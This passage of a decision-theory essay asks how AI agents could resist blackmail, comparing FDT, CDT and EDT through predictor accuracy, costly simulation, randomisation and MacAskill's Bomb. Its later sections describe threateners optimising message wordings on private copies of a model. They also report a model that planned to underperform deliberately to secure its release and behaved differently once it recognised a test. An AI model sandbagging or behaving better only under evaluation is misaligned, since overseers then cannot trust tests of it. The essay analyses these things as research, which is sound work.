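A LessWrong user called dxu makes an argument that sounds similar but does not require anyone to run a copy. dxu argues that the person reading the demand in a blackmail story might be real or hypothetical, and that their own decision settles which. On this view, someone who pays is almost certainly real, while someone who refuses is probably in a situation that never came about. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu meant, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.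 His reply seems right for a causal reasoner, because a hypothetical reader that nobody simulates has no effect on the blackmailer. The argument therefore works only for someone who already accepts that a choice can settle what others predicted.

### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

UDT and FDT agents have to work out what would happen if their algorithm paid or refused. But an algorithm with a fixed input has only one possible output, just as a sum has only one answer, so one of the two suppositions is mathematically impossible. There is no accepted theory of how to reason about such impossible suppositions, which are called logical counterfactuals.

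Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT would ideally have an operator that supposes a mathematical statement is true and works out what else would change, but they do not know how to define one. Their formula instead relies on the graph *G*, which already records what depends on the output of the agent's procedure. They say that how an agent could learn such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

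Soares and Fallenstein explain why it is difficult to avoid the problem by using ordinary conditional probability, as in EDT with policies. An AI that knows its own code well enough gives zero probability to the answer it will not give, so it cannot work out what that answer would be evidence of. Allowing for accidents does not fix this. If only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could make the AI refuse, then refusing is evidence that a cosmic ray has damaged it, and it may pay partly to avoid that news.

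The proof-based method goes wrong in a different way when it evaluates a program that always refuses. It can prove that the program does not pay, and in standard logic a false supposition implies anything, including that if the program paid, the outcome would be 0. If the method considers paying first, it will pick paying as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that this cannot happen when the method evaluates itself, because if it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which is a contradiction. So the Retro Blackmail result holds, but it depends on the method evaluating itself and does not carry over to other programs.

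Schwarz makes a related objection to FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, even a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned like that, they would conclude that paying leads both to blackmail and to no blackmail. He adds that if an agent supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities are no longer coherent, because arithmetic rules out what it is supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is covered by a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

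He also worries about how far the supposition extends. Suppose an FDT agent would refuse one blackmailer and pay another who makes a different demand. When it imagines paying the first, should it still assume it would pay the second? If not, it might choose its answer to one demand because of the benefits of a different answer to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to decide this.

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses in this situation. If it in fact pays, that supposition is false but not contradictory, since agents that refuse could exist. This looks promising for blackmail. If the AI had been that kind of agent, its original code would have been different, and the researcher would have read that code and left the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent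 asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They answer that the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicted its actual function had predicted the new one instead, which brings back the original difficulty. This objection seems less damaging if the agent supposes that its code was different from the time it was written, but then someone has to say what else about the past would have been different.

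Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical. Mathematicians easily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that it could not have been false. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of a general theory, enough to work out how a particular predictor's forecast would change. *Cheating Death in Damascus* relies on one principle that any acceptable theory would have to include: all instances of a function give the same output for the same input. That is enough for Retro Blackmail if the researcher has an exact copy of the agent. But in October 2022 Schwarz still described FDT as only a sketch, unlike CDT and EDT, which have precise formulations.

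The gap matters more when the threatener's copy of the agent is inexact. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if it were rewritten in another programming language or disguised. They also describe an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The right answer seems clear in that case, but they know of no general method for finding it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that there is no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

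Two of that paper's examples differ in whether the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. In one, a predictor looks up the agent's future location in a reliable appointment book, and the paper treats the entry as depending on the procedure. In the other, a predictor goes only by eye colour, which happens to match people's choices 99 per cent of the time, and the paper treats the prediction as independent of the procedure. An FDT agent would refuse a blackmailer who relied on such a book, if the book was reliable enough, but would pay one who chose her victims by eye colour, since refusing would not have kept her away. A blackmailer who has only studied other models from the same company falls somewhere between the two, and FDT can't be applied to her case until someone works out how far her prediction depends on the agent's procedure.

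## How well must an AI be predicted before refusing pays?

Even a predictor who studies an AI's decision procedure can make mistakes. An AI that refuses will therefore sometimes face a threat that a perfect predictor would never have made, and it will suffer the full loss. Refusing can still be the better policy if such threats are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on the size of the demand compared with the loss.

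### The condition for refusing

Let *r* be the chance that the threatener makes her threat if the AI's policy is to refuse, and *p* the chance that she makes it if the AI's policy is to pay. Suppose that the harm always follows a refusal and never follows a payment. An AI that refuses expects to lose *r* × L and an AI that pays expects to lose *p* × D, so refusing is better when

*r* × L < *p* × D, which is the same as *r*/*p* < D/L.

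If the threatener predicts perfectly, *r* is zero and refusing is better however small the demand is. If she ignores what the target would do, *r* equals *p*, and refusing is better only when D is larger than L. Between these extremes, whether refusing is better depends on how much less often she threatens refusers than payers.

In Mechanical Blackmail, D is $1,000 and L is $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always threatens agents that would pay, so *p* is 1, and who threatens refusers by mistake 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 per cent, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so by their own reasoning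 it should still refuse. The figure is probably a slip for 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100. The two policies cost the same at 0.1 per cent.

The virus case needs far less accuracy because D is two thirds of L. If the researcher always releases the virus on AIs that would pay, refusing is better unless she also releases it on more than two thirds of those that would refuse. If she released it on half of them, a refuser would lose $75 million on average, compared with $100 million for a payer. These figures assume that a crash would cost the AI $150 million, which is the minimum. If a crash cost $1 billion, paying would be better if she released the virus on more than a tenth of refusers.

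Suppose instead that the threatener is equally accurate about both kinds of agent and threatens whenever she predicts payment. If her accuracy is *a*, then *p* = *a* and *r* = 1 − *a*, and refusing is better when *a* is greater than L/(L + D). Soares and Fallenstein stress that predictors need not be perfect to create problems of this kind, and give the example of programmers who can foresee an AI's choice with 90 per cent accuracy. That would be plenty in the virus case and far too little in Mechanical Blackmail:

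| | Virus case | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| D/L | 2/3 | 1/1,000 |
| Accuracy above which refusing is better | 60% | about 99.9% |
| Average loss from refusing, at 90% accuracy | $15 million | $100,000 |
| Average loss from paying, at 90% accuracy | $90 million | $900 |

Real threateners may not keep to the terms. If a threatener carries out only a fraction *f* of refused threats, and does the harm anyway after a fraction *g* of payments, refusing is better when *r* × *f* × L is less than *p* × (D + *g* × L). Both changes favour refusal, so refusing is hardest to justify against a threatener who always keeps her word. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail published the information after 1 per cent of payments, paying would cost $11,000 on average and the tolerable error rate would rise from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

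### How much the threatener has to lose

A threatener also decides how sure of payment she needs to be before she acts, and this affects *r*. A researcher who cares only about her average winnings needed a 60 per cent chance of payment. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

Suppose half of her possible targets would pay and half would refuse, and she knows how reliable her predictions are. To be that sure, she must threaten at least 1,000 payers for every refuser. Because the two groups are the same size, *r* is at most a thousandth of *p*, and refusing is better below that limit. In the virus case, she must threaten at least three payers for every two refusers, which again matches the AI's limit. The limits match because in both cases she stands to gain what the AI would pay and to lose what the AI would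 lose.

This protection weakens if most targets pay. If 90 per cent of AIs would pay after the virus was out, the researcher would be confident enough to release it without examining any of them. An AI that refused would then be certain to lose $150 million. Refusing is safer when other AIs refuse too, because the threatener then has to find out whether her target would pay.

The case for refusal also weakens if the threatener has little to lose. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to. Suppose a machine carries out the threat automatically if Bob refuses. Alice breaks even if one target in three pays, so she can threaten two refusers for every payer without losing money. But refusing is better for Bob only if she threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. Much of the case for refusal in the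 virus example therefore depends on the stipulation that a crash would hurt the researcher as much as the AI.

### When looking costs something

So far the threatener has always tried to predict her target, but prediction takes effort and she may not bother. The main example in Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 work on paid simulation is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have instructed it to take both the profit and her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and declines.

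If Alice can simulate Bobble, the AI, for $7,000, the game gains an equilibrium in which the two do business. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. Here, Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Some cheating has to remain, because if Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop checking, and then Bobble would start cheating. At 7 per cent, a check saves Alice $7,000 on average, exactly what it costs. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

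Kovařík and colleagues prove that, barring certain ties, when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes an outcome possible that is better for both players, provided it takes few enough resources. In other games it can hurt one or both players. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, any benefit from simulation goes to the simulator. Both can lose if, for example, they could start a profitable business but one must later protect the earnings with a password. A partner who could simulate the choice of password would steal the money, so the business never starts.

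Blackmail is closer to a group of games that includes the Threat Game, which has one equilibrium favouring each player. In the virus case, if designers choose the AI's policy in advance, there is one equilibrium in which the AI pays and the researcher releases the virus, and another in which the AI refuses and she doesn't release it. If she always simulates the AI, only the second remains. But if simulation costs anything at all, the first remains too, because a researcher who is sure of payment has no reason to simulate the AI.

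The formula shows how often an AI must be simulated for refusing to be better. Suppose the researcher simulates the AI with probability *s* and otherwise releases the virus without simulating it. An AI that refuses suffers only when she does not simulate it, so *r* = 1 − *s* and *p* = 1. Refusing is better if she simulates the AI more than a third of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would have to simulate it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

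In a third equilibrium, the researcher looks exactly a third of the time. If each look costs her $15 million, a tenth of AIs refuse, which is just enough to make looking worth the cost. If the cost halves, only a twentieth refuse, and she still looks a third of the time. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is typical. Over wide ranges of cost, making simulation cheaper changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's. So making AIs cheaper to inspect would not necessarily lead threateners to inspect them more often.

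A threatener might even prefer not to know whether an AI would refuse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that ignorance can be a strategic advantage. If everyone knew that the researcher never looked at an AI's code, refusing would no longer deter her, and designers would have a reason to build AIs that pay.

### Leaving the answer to chance

The 2023 model assumes that the simulator can foresee even random choices. In a 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues assume that she learns only the odds. The difference matters to a target that randomises, such as an AI that pays half the time once the virus is out. If the researcher can foresee each random choice, she releases the virus only when the AI will pay, and the AI loses $50 million on average. If she knows only the odds, releasing the virus would bring her $50 million on average and cost her $75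 million, so she doesn't release it, and the AI does as well as one that always refuses.

This illustrates a general result, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes to von Stengel and Zamir. A player who can commit to a mixed strategy, meaning fixed odds of choosing each option, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players choose simultaneously. The guarantee fails if the opponent can foresee the random draw, as with the robot that plays rock-paper-scissors.

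Randomising can also make refusal much less risky when predictors make mistakes. An AI in Mechanical Blackmail could pay 99 per cent of the time and refuse 1 per cent of the time. Threatening it would earn the blackmailer $990 on average and cost her $10,000, so she won't threaten it if she knows the odds. If she threatens it by mistake, it loses $10,990 on average, while an AI that always refuses would lose $1,000,000. The randomising AI does better than one that always pays if she threatens it less than about 9 per cent as often. For an AI that always refuses to do better, she must threaten it less than 0.1 per cent as often.

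The policy works only because the blackmailer has so much to lose, and only if she notices the 1 per cent chance of refusal. She might easily mistake the AI for one that always pays. Setting the odds of refusal only just high enough to deter her is also unwise. If an AI in the virus case paid 59 per cent of the time, just below the researcher's limit of 60, releasing the virus would cost her only $2.5 million on average. She might release it out of spite or because she had slightly misjudged the odds, and the AI would lose $120.5 million on average. If the AI always refused, releasing the virus would cost her $150 million.

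*Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves a general version of this warning. In almost all games, the best commitment is stable if it is a definite choice and unstable if it involves randomising. A commitment is unstable if the player responding to it can greatly harm the player who made it while giving up very little. The player making the commitment can avoid this by choosing odds a safe distance from the limit.

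Learning only the odds also makes trust harder to establish. In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, but it could steal the loan. Alice can simulate it for $2,000. Bob does best to make the robot honest only about 83 per cent of the time, the lowest rate at which lending is worthwhile for Alice. At that rate, her expected profit from lending is too small to cover the cost of simulation, so she doesn't simulate the robot or lend the money.

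Simulation helps again if Alice can offer a more cautious loan, which would earn each of them $10,000 and put only $25,000 at risk. Bob then usually makes the robot honest about 88 per cent of the time, because below that rate Alice would switch to the cautious loan and he would earn less. Kovařík and colleagues also find that simulation can help when players need to both coordinate and trust each other. In games like the one with the password, simulation can work better when it reveals only the odds, because a random password stays secret.

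According to one of their theorems, learning the odds cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before responding, as a blackmail victim does. The theorem does not apply to refusing blackmail, however, because it assumes that the simulated player never responds in a way that is worse for both than some alternative. Refusing in Mechanical Blackmail is such a response, since it costs each side $1,000,000, while paying would have cost the AI $1,000 and earned the blackmailer $1,000. The theorem is also about benefits to both players, whereas refusing is meant to protect the target at the threatener's expense.

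### How well outsiders can simulate present systems

How close a real threatener can come to these models depends first on what she can access. Some developers publish the weights of their AI models, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run an exact copy in private, as often as they like. Stolen weights are just as useful until the developer replaces the model with a new version. With most other models, outsiders can only send queries and read the answers, and the company running the model may notice them doing so.

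Outsiders can often get access to a near-identical copy of an AI even without its weights. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people routinely copy software, and that different people may use near-identical copies of the same agent to act for them. A threatener could sign up with the company that supplies her target's agent and practise on her own copy. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that researchers can run large, low-cost experiments on AI agents, with stakes that mirror those in the real world. A blackmailer can run such experiments too.

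Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one test shows only what a model might do, and estimating the odds takes many. This makes the 2024 model the more realistic of the two. The surer of payment a threatener has to be, the more tests she needs. If a copy pays six times in a row, she can be 95 per cent confident that it pays more than 60 per cent of the time, which is enough for the virus case. To be equally confident that it pays more than 99.9 per cent of the time, as Mechanical Blackmail requires, she needs about 3,000 payments without a refusal. She could run that many tests on her own machine, but if she has to use a company's servers, the company might notice 3,000 forged blackmail letters.

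More tests do not help if the copy differs from the target in a way that affects whether it pays. Companies that deploy a model usually give it standing instructions that outsiders cannot see, and the same model may pay under one set and refuse under another. An agent may also keep a memory of past events, or need a person's approval before it sends a large sum. A threatener who knows the weights perfectly could still be wrong about any of these.

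Such differences make secret refusal policies dangerous, for the same reason as a patch installed after the theft. If the researcher's copy pays and she doesn't know that the owner has instructed the target never to pay, *r* equals *p* and the instruction only increases the AI's loss. To benefit, the owner has to tell her about the instruction and give her reason to believe it.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to know if its coding assistant is safe. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is malicious, and assumes that a malicious assistant would sabotage 1 per cent of tasks at random. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. But this reasoning fails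 if a malicious assistant can tell when it is being tested and behave well until the tests are over.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues report that deployed language models have sometimes recognised that they were being tested. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers because a high score would have prevented its release, but then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and gave the right ones. Models still scored unimpressively on benchmarks of this kind of awareness in 2025, but the researchers expected steady improvement. Their examples concern safety tests and give no values for *r* or *p* in blackmail.

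A blackmailer who tests a copy of a model is in the same position as the company. If the model recognises her forged letter as a test and refuses, she may trust the result and leave the model alone. But once she knows that models can refuse in tests and still pay real blackmailers, she learns little from a refusal and may threaten models that would really refuse. Recognising tests is therefore a disadvantage for an AI that would refuse anyway, unless it can show that it behaves the same way in tests and under real threats.

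### Searching for wording that works

A threatener with a private copy of the AI can test thousands of versions of a message on it. She could change the tone or the deadline, split the demand into smaller payments, or claim that the AI's owner has already agreed to pay. She then sends the real AI only the version that worked best, so it never sees her failed attempts.

Suppose an AI reliably pays in response to one wording in 1,000 and refuses all the others. It would look like an almost perfect refuser to anyone who tested it with a few messages. But if a blackmailer tries different wordings on a copy of the AI, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works within 1,000 attempts, and more than a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. She can then test that message on the copy again before sending it to the AI. In the formula, this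 AI counts as a payer, because its chance of facing a threat is close to *p*.

These figures are only a guide, because an AI's responses to different wordings are not independent. If it refuses one message, it may well refuse similar ones, which makes a blind search slower. But the blackmailer can build on messages that nearly worked, and if she has the AI's weights, she can calculate which changes to the wording make payment more likely. A message that works on the copy may still fail if the real AI has instructions or memories that the copy lacks.

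A refusal policy therefore has to hold for every wording a threatener might find, which is much stricter than refusing most of the time. An AI that meets this requirement benefits from close examination, because the threatener learns that threats are useless. If an AI gives in to a few wordings, close examination is dangerous because it may reveal them, so the owner has good reason to keep the weights secret and limit how many messages a stranger can send.

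## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

Even an AI that refuses demands however they are worded will sometimes receive one, because real predictors make mistakes. When the policies are judged before any threat is made, the AI was right to have a policy of refusing. That comparison doesn't settle whether it should still refuse once the virus is out, and many philosophers think it should pay.

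### Ruin or one dollar

Schwarz makes the objection with a case in which someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. Under FDT, they should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

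He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people will react, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. He also stipulates that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would not discourage later blackmailers.

FDT recommends refusing in this example only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily good at predicting who will pay. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, she must threaten refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. The victim must also have been almost certain of this from the start. If they thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that she sends the same letter to everyone, refusing would cost at least $10,000 on average and paying would cost $1, so FDT would recommend paying. Few real victims could be that sure, so in practice FDT and Schwarz would usually both recommend paying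 a demand this small. They still disagree in principle, because Schwarz would pay however good the predictor was.

He doesn't claim that this case refutes FDT. He thinks refusing would be insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and he accepts that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

### Two ways to measure success

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Suppose the blackmailer considers 10 million people who would pay and 10 million who would refuse. She threatens all the payers and, by mistake, one refuser.

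| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive a demand | 10 million | 1 |
| Average loss among those who receive a demand | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss across the whole group | $1 | $0.10 |

Among people who receive a demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse, but refusers do ten times better overall because they so rarely receive one.

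A reader of Schwarz's post argued that, under the example's assumptions, the situations in which refusers lose are less likely than those in which they gain, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thought it more appropriate to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admitted he could not prove this was the better test.

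He accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should consider which problems it will face. Even then, FDT might not be the best choice, since someone might set out to punish agents that use it. He also points out that FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own dispositions. In his Procreation example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. The man values existing even if he is miserable, so FDT tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent would.

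An engineer would have no reason to want that result. Counterfactual Blackmail does not raise the same difficulty. The researcher reads the code of the AI she intends to threaten, so the AI's own disposition to refuse protects it.

Another reader suggested that a blackmail victim benefits from being thought irrational, which is compatible with being rational. Schwarz agreed that this reputation helps, but thought the victim would also, in a sense, be better off actually being irrational. There is little difference between seeming and being irrational for an AI whose code the researcher can read accurately, because she will see through any pretence.

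### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every situation. A predictor could reward people for always choosing the alphabetically first option, but that would not make this rule a good way to decide. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma.

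They count what the agent would do as part of its behaviour, so a problem can be fair even if someone acts on a prediction. A blackmailer who threatens everyone she expects to pay is fair in this sense, because an agent can avoid the threat by being predictably unwilling to pay. If she instead punished agents for using FDT, that would be unfair, because nothing they chose to do would help.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this definition of fairness is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what each agent does, but the problem still seems unfair, because the FDT agent always loses while agents that follow other theories might win. It would be better to compare an FDT agent facing a copy of itself with a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a general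 way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem favours FDT because of how it uses the word "depends". A defender of CDT could say that blackmail isn't a fair problem, because once the blackmail letter has arrived, the outcome depends partly on the letter, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT could take "depends" to be about evidence, in which case EDT would often do best. Schwarz sees no independent standard by which FDT always wins.

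This is a serious problem for the claim that FDT is the correct theory of rationality. It matters less to a designer, who can ask which threateners an AI is likely to meet and how they will choose their targets.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to find it odd that an agent would refuse while holding the letter, as though it could control an event in its past. They reply that CDT has a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, where a CDT agent can take only one action but decides by imagining that it takes others. They argue that if it makes sense to say this agent controls its action, it makes just as much sense to say an FDT agent controls the output of its decision procedure. This answers the charge that FDT agents are deluded, but it does not explain why someone should accept a large loss that they could still avoid.

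### MacAskill's Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill presses that point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case that involves no blackmailer. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated this person to find out which box they would take. She put the bomb in Left if she expected them to take Right, and otherwise kept both boxes empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She explained in a note that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The person is the last one in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

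Under FDT, they should take Left. If their decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would have chosen it too, so there would be no bomb and they would save $100. MacAskill thinks this is worse than any of the implausible advice from CDT or EDT. Taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain of their situation and of each option's outcome should take the option with the highest payoff.

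The choice has the same structure as blackmail. Taking Right is like paying a demand of $100, and taking Left is like refusing to pay when the threatened loss is a painful death. By the formula for imperfect predictors, Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. Someone who would not accept any sum to burn to death could therefore follow FDT and take Right. One reader proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, because people struggle to think clearly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Taking Left is much less shocking with a fine, though it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

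Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, compares the objection to criticising a gambler for losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favour. Another reader, Vaniver, compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But gamblers and passengers choose before they know the result, while the person in Bomb sees the bomb before choosing and can still take the other box.

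Demski argues more broadly that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that they can be judged by how well they do on average across everything that might have happened. In Bomb, people who would take Left almost always find it empty. MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier expectations would have absurd results, such as someone choosing an avocado sandwich because they used to expect to like it, even after finding that hummus is nicer. Demski replies that even by those earlier expectations, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich they turn out to prefer, so an agent that chooses by policy can still learn from its observations.

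Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same discussion that Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks of its own. In a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will rescue them only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 when they reach town. A hitchhiker who follows the principle would keep the money once safely in town, so a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. A defender of the principle can reply that the hitchhiker would benefit from being the sort of person who pays, even though paying would still be irrational.

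Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, noticed that MacAskill does not say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a person who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the person might be the simulation, but someone who cares only about their own fate should still decide as if they were real and take Right.

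UDT cannot take that kind of selfishness into account, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is choosing. Dai thinks this may be a problem when applying UDT to humans, but he sees no reason to give an AI such selfish preferences.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, argues that if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, taking one box in Newcomb's problem must be right. Someone who agrees with MacAskill could accept that the prediction depends on the procedure and still deny that this is any reason to take a box with a visible bomb in it.

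### Whether useful dispositions make acts rational

Philosophers debated this question before anyone proposed FDT. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but opening the safe is also dangerous, because the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught.

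The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber knows what the drug does and sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does nothing to deter the robber, who already knows the man is insane. Parfit concludes that it was rational to take the drug but irrational to burn the manuscripts.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues for a closer connection between a useful intention and the act that fulfils it. Two farmers would both benefit from helping each other harvest, but their crops ripen at different times. The farmer whose crops ripen first plans to sell up and move away after the harvest, so he has nothing to gain by returning the help. If he decides only by what will make his life go best from then on, he won't return it. The second farmer foresees this and refuses to help, so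 both are worse off.

The first farmer would gain by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return the favour. Gauthier argues that the farmer cannot do this if he believes keeping his word would be irrational. Giving the assurance and then keeping it is the farmer's best course overall, and Gauthier takes that as a reason to help when the time comes.

Parfit tests Gauthier's view with a case about threats. Two people are on a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other makes himself ignore all threats, because that is the only way to stay free. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he receives a coconut. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die, since it had been rational to become someone who ignores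 threats. He later decided that people need not keep a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better.

Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier with the idea of choosing policies, but his 1994 position doesn't always support refusing blackmail. He holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects that doing so will leave one worse off than if one had never formed it. Suppose someone who intended to refuse receives the letter in Mechanical Blackmail anyway. Without that intention, they would have paid $1,000, but acting on it will cost them $1,000,000. By this test they should pay, whereas FDT makes no exception for this case.

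In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis responds to Gauthier's earlier paper on nuclear deterrence. Lewis agrees with almost all of it but rejects the step they both consider vital. He adds that there is no paradox if retaliation would serve some genuine purpose, or if someone has deliberately staked their reputation on carrying out the threat. The second exception doesn't apply in Schwarz's $1 case, because he stipulates that there will be no later blackmailers.

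Gauthier also argued that, under the standard theory of self-interest, people should adopt his theory instead. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, and if the standard theory is false, what it implies people should believe does not matter. The same objection applies to the argument that FDT must be correct because a CDT agent would often choose to become an FDT agent.

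Demski claims more carefully that CDT and EDT would often recommend switching to FDT, while FDT would recommend keeping FDT. That counts in favour of FDT if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a good theory should recommend its own continued use. Parfit disagrees, because he thinks the true theory of rationality might recommend acquiring dispositions that will sometimes lead people to act irrationally.

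### Keeping a commitment

Elias Schmied suggested in 2026 that the two sides would find it easier to agree if they described refusal as a matter of commitment. Nearly everyone accepts that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now, to do in every future situation whatever it would have been best to commit to doing. Someone who kept this commitment would mostly behave like an FDT agent, without needing to believe that refusing is rational or that their choice affects the past. They could see refusing as loyalty to their earlier self, even if they bitterly regretted having to do it.

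On this description, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" studies how people should bind themselves to choices that may be irrational when the time comes. Schmied offers this mainly to help the two sides understand each other. He doubts that it can avoid the deeper disagreements, and he thinks the defenders of FDT are closer to the truth.

One reply is that this gives up the word "rational" too soon, because calling something rational partly means that one should do it. There may be a theory under which people should always do what is rational, and its supporters shouldn't concede that refusing is irrational before anyone has ruled that theory out. Schmied answered that rationality could have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. Both sides could then keep the word, but they would still have to say which part matters more when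 the two conflict.

### What a designer has to decide

The two sides can agree on much of what to build. On Parfit's theory, it is rational to acquire a disposition to ignore threats when having it can be expected to do more good than harm. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate agents as well as acts. The best kind of agent may then be one that resists blackmail, even if each refusal is irrational. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about more than its own payoff, for instance one too proud to give in. Yudkowsky and Soares would build an agent that follows FDT. All of them have reason to build an AI that refuses if the researcher will read its code accurately and adjust her plans to what she finds.

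MacAskill warns that the best procedure for an AI to run will be much messier than any standard theory, and will depend on the AI's computing power and the world it operates in. So a designer has to estimate how often threateners will make mistakes, whichever theory of rationality is correct.

The disagreement about rationality still affects how the AI will regard its own refusal policy. Parfit argues that once a disposition has become disastrous, it is rational to try to lose it. An AI that accepted this would try to drop its policy as soon as a demand arrived, and a researcher who foresaw that it would manage to do so could safely threaten it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent holding the letter would not want to switch to CDT, because it would expect to be blackmailed more if it were willing to switch. A designer who thinks it is irrational to refuse can still build an AI that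 refuses, but has to make sure the AI cannot abandon the policy when refusing has bad consequences.

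## What if the threatener commits first?

Refusal protects the AI in Counterfactual Blackmail because the researcher reads its code before she decides whether to release the virus. If a threatener instead commits to carrying out her threat before she learns anything about her target, she can't hold back when she meets an AI that refuses, and the AI suffers the loss.

### Alice, Bob and the button

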